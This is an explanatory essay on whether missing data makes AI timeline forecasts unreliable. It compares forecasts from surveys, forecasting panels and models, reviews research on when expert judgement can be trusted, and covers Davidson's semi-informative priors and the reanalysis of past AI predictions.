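# Whether missing data makes forecasts of AI timelines unreliable

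## What AI timeline forecasts claim and what data they would need

An AI timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, usually some version of matching or surpassing human workers. AI researchers, professional forecasters, bloggers and the heads of AI companies make such forecasts, and governments and investors plan around them. Their dates vary widely. In November 2026, one well-known group of forecasters expected AI to be able to take over AI research during 2027. In a large survey of AI researchers published two months earlier, the date for automating every occupation was 2098.

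AI timeline forecasts cover several different events, which is part of why dating them is difficult. None of these events has ever happened, and people dispute the measurements that might show how near they are.

### The targets

The loosest target is transformative AI, which means AI with any capabilities that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The recent figures closest to this target are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute regularly polls AI scientists, economists, industry and policy people, and superforecasters, who are people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It asked where AI would stand by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, the experts assigned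 a 35% probability to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the top level, where Silver placed the rise of humans.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at human level, but forecasters define it differently. LEAP defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human. A footnote on the same page instead says "top human performance", which is a higher standard. The panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. A looser definition can put the arrival of AGI in the past. The Romanian technology site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), reported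 an October 2026 online poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3% said that AGI already existed. That poll defined AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The poll is small and proves little about AI, but it illustrates how much the date can depend on the definition.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when every occupation could be fully automated, whether or not it actually is. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The newest round dates from December 2024, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026) reported its results.

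The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones inside AI companies. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the arrival of an automated coder as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest dates for the superhuman AI researcher.

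Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has separate questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put estimates of this type at about five years from 2025. (Theirs is a review from the research organisation RAND; language models drafted most of it and the researchers checked it.)

The table compares these forecasts by median date, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened.

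| Forecasters | Target | Median date | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures (Lifland), in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company prefers AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI | 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures (Kokotajlo), in Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coder: a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | mid-2028 | April 2026 |
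| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI by the platform's own criteria, some of which include robotics | about 2030 | 2025 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | December 2024 |
| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, within a cost limit | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
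| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Full automation of labour: every occupation could be fully automated | 2098 | December 2024 |

Some of the spread is reasonable, because a company could hand its programming to AI long before a machine can do a plumber's work. The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts rows is harder to justify. If the definitions are taken literally, the two dates should nearly coincide, since a machine that does every task better than a person can also do every job that consists of those tasks. According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Specialists also misread these targets. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the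 survey's instruction excludes.

Deploying AI takes additional time after it becomes capable of the work. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He separately estimates how long after AGI it would take for AI to actually do half of them, giving a 25% chance to less than three years and 50% to less than ten.

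The last column of the table matters as much as the others. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027. At the end of that year its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that things were going somewhat slower and that his own prediction was now "around 2030". The Independent reported the change in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April 2026 he had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the whole AI Futures group expected the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, during 2027, so the April row of the table already looks out of date. Someone who quotes "the AI Futures date" without a month and a milestone could mean almost any year from 2027 to 2030.

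### Dates as probabilities

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster studies twenty half-built railway lines and gives each one a 25% chance of opening by 2028, a 50% chance by 2031 and a 75% chance by 2037. These figures sketch a probability distribution over dates. The median is 2031, which means she thinks each line is as likely to open by then as to open later or never. She is not predicting that it will open in 2031.

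Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If the railway forecaster is well calibrated, about five of her lines will be open by 2028, ten by 2031 and fifteen by 2037.

Alexander's AGI forecast has the same form: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The range extends further after the median than before it, as in most such forecasts, because the event cannot happen in the past but can always take longer. He reserves the remaining 25% mainly for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". Reporting only "2034" leaves out this uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, therefore recommends giving two points of the distribution. For the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, he gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

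A forecast's conditions get lost in the same way. The LEAP experts' 50% date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and the chance by 2065, the experts' 75% date, is about 60% (three-quarters of 80%). The unconditional 50% date therefore falls between 2050 and 2065. This arithmetic is rough because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's opinion, but it shows that "experts say 2050" is too early even as a summary of these experts' answers.

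### Uncertain and unreliable

An uncertain forecast, which spreads its probability widely, can still be reliable, meaning that its probabilities match what happens. In the railway example, suppose a second forecaster is 90% sure of each line that it will open in 2030 or 2031, and six of the twenty do. Her forecasts were precise but unreliable. The first forecaster left a quarter of her probability for dates after 2037. If the share of lines that open in each period matches her probabilities, her forecasts were reliable, even if they were little help to passengers.

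A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over the century will rarely be proved wrong, but her forecast won't be useful. Widening a forecast also doesn't correct a bias in one direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the general public, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little. When nearly everyone errs in the same direction, uncertainty alone doesn't explain the error.

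AGI can arrive only once, so forecasters will have only one outcome to check their predictions against. Whenever it comes, the date will be compatible with most of their distributions. Alexander's, for example, gives some probability to both 2027 and 2060. Nobody can therefore establish whether forecasts of AGI's arrival are well calibrated, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. Readers have to infer a timeline forecast's reliability from other things, such as the forecaster's record on nearer-term questions and the quality of the evidence behind the forecast.

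### How people arrive at a date

Forecasters commonly use four methods. In personal judgement, one person weighs everything they know and estimates the odds, as Alexander does. Polling combines such judgements from many people with relevant knowledge or good forecasting records, as AI Impacts and LEAP do. Extending a trend means choosing a quantity that has grown steadily and projecting when it will reach a level that represents the target. Building a model means specifying how several quantities, such as computing power and research labour, affect one another, and then calculating how they will change.

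In practice, forecasters combine these methods. Lifland and colleagues considered several extrapolated trends alongside a model's output, then chose their dates by judgement. But each method needs different data. Judgement and polls need some record of how often such judgements have been right. Extrapolating a trend requires good measurements and a well-chosen threshold to extrapolate to. A model needs all of this, plus values for quantities that, in AI research, often only the companies can observe.

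### What "no trustworthy data" can mean

People who distrust timeline forecasts often say that there are no trustworthy data behind them. This can mean three different things.

Missing data can mean that there is no past case. Someone forecasting when a railway will open can look up how long hundreds of earlier lines took, but AGI has never arrived before. A forecaster who wants a base rate has to pick a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to count, and it's not obvious whether the right set is big inventions, earlier promises in AI research or something else. Sarma and colleagues call AGI unprecedented and historical analogies "of limited value" for that reason. More research will not fill this gap before AGI arrives. The best available substitute is to forecast intermediate milestones, because those forecasts can be checked sooner.

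The complaint can also mean that existing indicators measure badly. Much of the evidence on AI progress comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which AI systems are scored. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years (the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them) and that test questions leak into companies' training data. High scores may also be weak evidence of usefulness at work. The second International AI Safety Report calls this an "evaluation gap" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

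Even with flawless measurements, forecasters would have to decide what measured level of ability corresponds to the event they are forecasting. The most widely used trend is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The evaluation organisation METR measures it on software tasks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear how long the horizon must be before a company could do without its programmers, and that perhaps no finite length would be enough. Kokotajlo had cut his own requirement from three years to one that spring, at an 80% success rate, because one new model impressed him. His median forecast therefore moved partly because the measurements rose and partly because he lowered the horizon he thought necessary.

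Finally, the complaint can mean that good evidence exists but outsiders cannot see or check it. This matters most for estimating how much AI already speeds up AI development, since that feedback loop could bring every date in the table forward. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the public evidence as mixed. They cite a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon compress six years of progress, equal to that made between 2018 and 2024, into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%, but the superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The people best placed to know how close that assumption is to being true work at the AI companies. Probably few of them responded to the AI Impacts survey, because it recruits authors from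 academic venues, where the leading companies publish less and less.

In the autumn of 2026, a METR report gave outsiders better information about the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was then speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and the METR report was the biggest single reason.

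One outcome that a model gave a 4% chance does not prove the model wrong, and METR's figure is an estimate with a wide range. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thought some people were overreacting and put the chance of the 2027 date at somewhat under 50%. He also asked why anyone had needed METR's visit, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. Forecasters had heard those claims, but many had not known how much to believe.

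## Theoretical arguments about forecasting an event that has never happened

Nobody has seen AGI arrive, and some researchers think this alone is a reason to distrust forecasts of when it will, regardless of how earlier forecasts turned out. Their argument starts from research on when people acquire good judgement and leads to a dispute about how useful a probability is for an event with no precedent.

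### When experts acquire good judgement

Psychologists long disagreed about whether expert intuition was remarkable or poor. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that they had been studying experts in different fields. The sceptics had looked mainly at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while other researchers had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter does not change. An expert's competence depends on the task as well as the person.

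Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, came to a similar view from opposite starting points. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who seldom compare options in an emergency. They think of one plausible plan, imagine how it would go, and carry it out if it seems to work. They can do this because they have more than ten years of experience. Daniel Kahneman, as a young army psychologist in Israel, had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his certainty didn't fade.

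The two men agreed that an intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The person's confidence does not show whether the intuition deserves trust. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a later handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions appears only under particular conditions.

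Forecasters of AGI have no finished case to learn from, unlike fire commanders, who have seen many fires start and end. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) makes this point systematically, using ten pairs of task properties compiled from research on expertise. The first two columns below list these pairs in slightly plainer words, and the third applies them to AI timelines as of 2026.

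| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when | AI timelines in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing | Changing, as new systems and methods keep appearing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Both: a technology, and what companies and governments do about it |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree on what they are looking at | Disagreement, starting with what AGI means |
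| The problem is more predictable | The problem is less predictable | Less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | Some errors expected |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable | None on AGI itself, some on nearer milestones |
| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is available | Mixed: people can measure trends but have to choose the end point by judgement |
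| The problem splits into parts | The problem does not split into parts | It splits, though the parts are hard to estimate |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare | Models exist, but nobody can test them on AGI |

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala found that timeline forecasting had only one property clearly in the forecasters' favour: everybody expects and allows errors. They put particular weight on feedback, because expert performance drops steeply without it. They therefore expected timeline forecasts to be very poor, and they thought the old predictions they had collected supported this.

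Some of these properties, though, belong to the forecaster's method, which she can change. Armstrong and Sotala encourage people to break the problem up, build models and practise on related questions that do get answers. Forecasters do more of this now than when Armstrong and Sotala wrote. The AI Futures Project publishes its model, and the LEAP panelists answer questions at regular intervals. This improves the third column but doesn't fix it, because the practice gives feedback only about milestones, and nobody has practised forecasting the last step, from a milestone to AGI.

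Research on expertise also gives some support for modelling. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated that clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. The formulas had no extra knowledge, but they were consistent, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days. A timeline forecaster could similarly make her forecast less noisy by writing down her reasoning as a model, even with no past AGI to fit it to. The model would still have any bias in her approach towards dates that are too early or too late.

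Armstrong and Sotala also argue from disagreement among experts. We listen to experts because we think their training produces insight. If other people with the same training reach the opposite conclusion, the training evidently didn't settle the matter. Luke Muehlhauser gave an example in a 2013 essay for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a 2009 conversation, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it pretty obvious that an AI able to improve itself would arrive within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable. One of them may have had excellent reasons, but an outsider who can't assess those reasons can't tell which of them did.

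### Steady work and insight

Lack of practice would matter less if AI progress were easy to predict. How predictable it is depends on what is still needed to build the AI. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish AI that results from "grind", meaning a great deal of work and money, from AI that needs an insight nobody has had yet.

People are fairly good at predicting the progress of long, laborious work. Companies' release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom ridiculous, even though making a game involves a lot of creative work. Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is an extreme example of this predictability, because the efforts of many engineers average out into a smooth curve.

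It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Mathematicians rarely predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture open since the nineteenth century, and such predictions can be badly wrong. In the MIRI essay, Muehlhauser retells a story about the mathematician David Hilbert. In the early 1920s Hilbert told an audience that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and some of them a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but that none would see a proof that a certain number was transcendental. The proof about the number came a few years later, Fermat's last theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open in 2013. If AGI depends on a missing insight, predicting when it will come is harder still, because nobody can say what the insight is about, whereas Hilbert knew exactly which statements needed proving.

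A forecast that extends steady growth implicitly assumes that AI can be reached through sustained work, without new insights. Armstrong and Sotala criticize many forecasters for never defending this assumption. Forecasters commonly predicted that AI would arrive in the year when computers matched the brain in operations per second, as if the software would then follow automatically.

Extending a trend can still beat expert opinion, as it did in computer chess. In 1989 David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion. According to the MIRI essay, one of the 43 named the correct year, 1997. Twenty-eight named later years, eleven of them 2010 or beyond, and one answered "never". Ray Kurzweil, who had extended the trend, was almost exactly right. But in chess, unlike in AGI, programs and champions play the same game under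 the same rules, so anyone could see how strong a program had to become. In 2013 Muehlhauser knew of no measure of AI progress that was regular enough to extrapolate and also had a level that would reliably indicate human-level AI. METR's time horizon is a serious candidate for the regular measure, but its users admit they don't know how long a horizon would indicate human-level AI.

The distinction between routine research and new insight is also less sharp than it looks. Moore's law stayed smooth because it depended on many inventions, none of them essential on its own. AI progress could be predictable for the same reason, even if it needs new ideas every year. The forecasts would fail if progress required a single large idea that no amount of ordinary research could replace. A rising trend is weak evidence against that possibility, since the trend could look the same until it reached the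 obstacle.

### What justifies a probability

Forecasters can respond to all this by giving wide ranges, with some probability for a missing insight and some for smooth progress. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask where such probabilities come from. Their subject was whether governments should act on estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement. Their argument also applies to forecasts of AI timelines, though some parts apply less strongly than others.

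Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from what happened to similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers they choose as the reference class, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change it by only 20% or so. They see no usable reference class for extinction from AI, because they think the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution are too different to teach anyone about superintelligent AI. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have a milder form of this problem. Humans have never gone extinct, but people have often set out to build something difficult and eventually succeeded or given up. How long that took is at least relevant to AGI's date, although forecasters can disagree about which inventions to count.

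Asteroid impacts show how theory can substitute for past cases. No human has witnessed an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often one occurs because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size rises. They can also use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI has no comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a method that assumes AGI needs about as much computation as the human brain, estimates the brain's computation, and predicts when computers will match it. They call these assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids. Because the method they criticise forecasts a date, this part of their argument applies fully to AI timelines.

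Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only ask people to trust her because she has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill may not transfer. A superb record on elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. They also show that track records can't reveal errors about very rare events. If two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a probability below 1%, she will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet on a broad mix of questions, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

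This problem with rare events mostly doesn't affect timelines, because people disagree about whether AGI by some year has a 10% or a 50% chance, and errors that large show up quickly. If a forecaster gives 25% to events that really have a 50% chance, an accurate forecaster will very probably have a better Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, after about fifty independent questions. Skill on those questions may still not transfer to forecasting AGI. Questions about next year's AI systems are much closer to AGI than questions about elections, but how much closer is again a matter of judgement.

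Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones. They think that if someone has predicted several milestones well, she is more likely to predict others well. They object to AGI forecasts because of how the target is defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number. But the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which in their view is weak evidence about whether AI will replace workers. So a forecaster may have to choose between a target that she can predict and one that matters.

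Their standard of proof also comes from politics. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, but they don't object to companies using forecasts privately. Someone deciding what to study or how much to save doesn't have to persuade a sceptic. A commenter on the essay pointed out that uncertainty is also a problem for forecasts of late arrival. If nobody can justify a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, nobody can justify a 2% chance either, and a government that plans for late arrival is relying on a forecast too.

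### Probabilities without a base rate

The usual reply is that people can use probabilities for events that happen only once. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Scott Alexander, 2024) gives the example of a client who asks Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, whether Joe Biden will be impeached. Suppose the team answers 17%. It can't get this figure by counting outcomes across many identical Biden presidencies. But the team is well calibrated, other good forecasters would arrive at a similar figure, and the team revises it sensibly when there is news. An oil trader who used Samotsvety's numbers would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number a probability.

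He also separates a probability from the amount of knowledge behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you know is biased if you have no idea in which direction. The probability is a measure of how likely each outcome is, and readers can ask the forecaster how much thought went into it. Saying "unlikely" instead wouldn't make the forecaster better informed, and it would hide whether she meant 5% or 25%.

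This argument refutes the claim that one-off events can't have probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that claim. They cite an earlier version of Alexander's argument and say they largely agree with it. They object specifically to forecasts about extinction, which they consider bad. Samotsvety's record is weaker support for those forecasts, because the team earned its reputation on questions that were eventually resolved. That record justifies trusting its next forecast on a similar question. Alexander concedes that people should have less confidence in probabilities about AI than in those about impeachment, and less in those about impeachment than in a weather forecast.

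In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available on catastrophic risk, but recommends that analysts use other tools as well as probability to express uncertainty.

Alexander's best argument is that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world would have to put the chance at 50%. Almost everyone rejects that figure, which shows that they know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. The argument is stronger when applied to dates. If total ignorance meant 50%, a person would have to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and also a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. That would imply no chance of it arriving between those dates, which is a strong opinion for someone who knows nothing. Any sensible distribution over dates therefore has to draw on some knowledge.

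In the MIRI essay, Muehlhauser drew only a modest conclusion from that knowledge. He thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or that it was more than 100 years away. Some current forecasts, including Alexander's 75% chance of AGI by 2045, would break this rule if it still held. Either the evidence since 2013 justifies the extra confidence or the forecasters are overconfident, and we can't tell which from theory.

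### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to calculate what chance a person with very little knowledge should give to AGI by the end of 2036. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting at which the field of AI began. Since then she has heard only how many researchers and how much computing power the field uses, and that it has not yet produced AGI.

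Davidson started from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats every year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace initially treated all values of that chance as equally likely, which makes the chance of success in the first year 50%. Applied to AI, the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of the Dartmouth meeting. Davidson rejects this because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. The 91% becomes 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

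Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance. Call it 1/k, so that k = 300 means a chance of 1 in 300. In the simplest version of his framework, each year of failure adds one to the bottom of the fraction, and after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(n+k). The chance of another failure is then (n+k−1)/(n+k). Multiplying such fractions for m years in a row cancels nearly everything and leaves (n+k−1)/(n+k+m−1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one success in the next m years:

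m / (n + k + m − 1)

By the end of 2026 the field will have gone 70 years without AGI, counting from 1957. The table shows the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 for several values of k. For comparison, the middle column shows the ten-year chance that the same k would have given in 1957.

| First-year chance | Ten-year chance at the start (n = 0) | Ten-year chance after 70 failures (n = 70) |
|---|---|---|
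| 1/2 (Laplace) | 90.9% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The answer in the last column falls by a factor of 13 from top to bottom, entirely because of the choice of k, since every row assumes the same 70 failures. Across the rows, the failures greatly lower the estimate for someone who began with Laplace's absurd optimism but barely change it for someone who began with 1 in 1000. Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 70 years without it. At k = 300, for example, it would take 300 years of failure to halve the yearly chance.

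With k at 2 or more, this formula can't give a ten-year chance of AGI above 12.3%, so under its assumptions the record of failure alone can't justify a high probability. The record alone doesn't justify a very low probability either. Davidson points out that a chance below about 5% by 2036 would have to come mainly from a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

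The forecast therefore depends on the reasons for choosing k. Davidson looked for them in four reference classes, and considered the most relevant to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven successes from the history of science and technology, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of only successes overstates the chance of success, so he adjusted for the missing failures and arrived at a conservative estimate of 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success within a century. His optimistic estimate was 1/50.

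Davidson used other reference classes mostly as checks. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society, and if each had a high yearly chance of success, the world should expect several such upheavals per decade. To avoid that conclusion, he suggested a ceiling of 1/100 on the yearly chance. If history contains two developments on AGI's scale, their rarity suggests a ceiling of 1/130. The best data are on notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all the arguments behind it fairly weak. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

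With calendar years as trials, Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4%. But a year in which the field doubles in size surely counts for more than a year in the 1960s, so he also defined a trial as a 1% increase in either the total research done so far or the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so each year contained more trials, and the central estimate rose to 8% for research and 15% for computing power. These definitions remove the ceiling that the simple formula imposes, but they require new assumptions. For computing power, he had to guess whether the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million or $100 billion.

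Davidson combined these versions using weights he set by intuition, and he allowed for some chance that AGI is impossible. He estimated an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong rejected the whole approach in a reply to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's framework by the research institute Epoch AI. The commenter wrote that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. It's true that AGI research in 1957 was not literally a random draw. Davidson defends the trials as just a convenient way to spread probability over time, and says his inputs matter more. As a check, he tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps before AGI becomes possible. These gave much lower chances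 in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his framework to within a factor of two. The check helps more with the objection to trials than with doubts about k, which still rests on a few loosely similar cases.

Davidson left out all evidence about how capable AI already is and how fast it is improving, and he acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. The omission explains much of the gap between his estimates and current forecasts. The median LEAP expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, four times Davidson's central estimate and more than twice his highest, though his definition is somewhat stricter. A person could arrive at 80% rather than 20% because AI progress since 2021 greatly raised their estimate, or because they never accepted his value for k.

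## What became of earlier long-range predictions

People have published predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Armstrong and Sotala expected timeline forecasts to be poor, and they checked this against the largest collection of such predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the collection for the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) by searching the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which implied a date.

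### Ninety-five predictions, one date each

Very few of the 95 predictors gave a year with a probability attached. Some gave a range, some wrote "within thirty years", and some had superintelligence or a childlike AI in mind. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to the single year in which the person seemed to expect human-level AI. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which someone gave a 50% chance. For a survey he took the median respondent's date, so a poll of dozens of scientists counted the same as one journalist. If a predictor dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong left the date unchanged, because such predictions were few and split about evenly between the two.

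The midpoint rule can distort a prediction. A prediction of AI "in about 100 years" is assigned a date a century away, while one of AI "within about 100 years" is assigned a date fifty years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that two people who made these predictions probably don't disagree by half a century.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Predictions most often placed AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 fell in that range (34%), as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no detectable difference, and that recent predictions could well have the same faults as the failed ones.

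This gave some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The cynical explanation is that someone who predicts AI in about twenty years gets credit for working on something relevant, and nobody can prove her wrong during her current career.

A third of the predictions fall in a ten-year band, which is only a moderate concentration, and predicting AI the same number of years ahead each time doesn't prove bias. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will put her median date 20 years ahead, and will do so again every year until it arrives. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the more general point that some reasonable distributions over the date of AI look the same after time has passed.

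### Errors in the analysis

Part of the 2012 result came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of the data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It had a column for how the person had arrived at the date, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority". The paper had compared the 62 predictions with that label, which rested on unexplained expert opinion, with all the others, including those for which experts had given reasons. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a miscommunication about what the data meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

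Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the predictor's occupation, and Grace published the result:

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts counted only 13 predictions since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, and six each from futurists and others. Still, the table removes the support for the claim that experts and laypeople predict alike. The experts also differed among themselves. In these predictions, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The dates alone don't show whether AGI researchers know more about the problem or whether people who already think AGI is close are more likely to choose that job.

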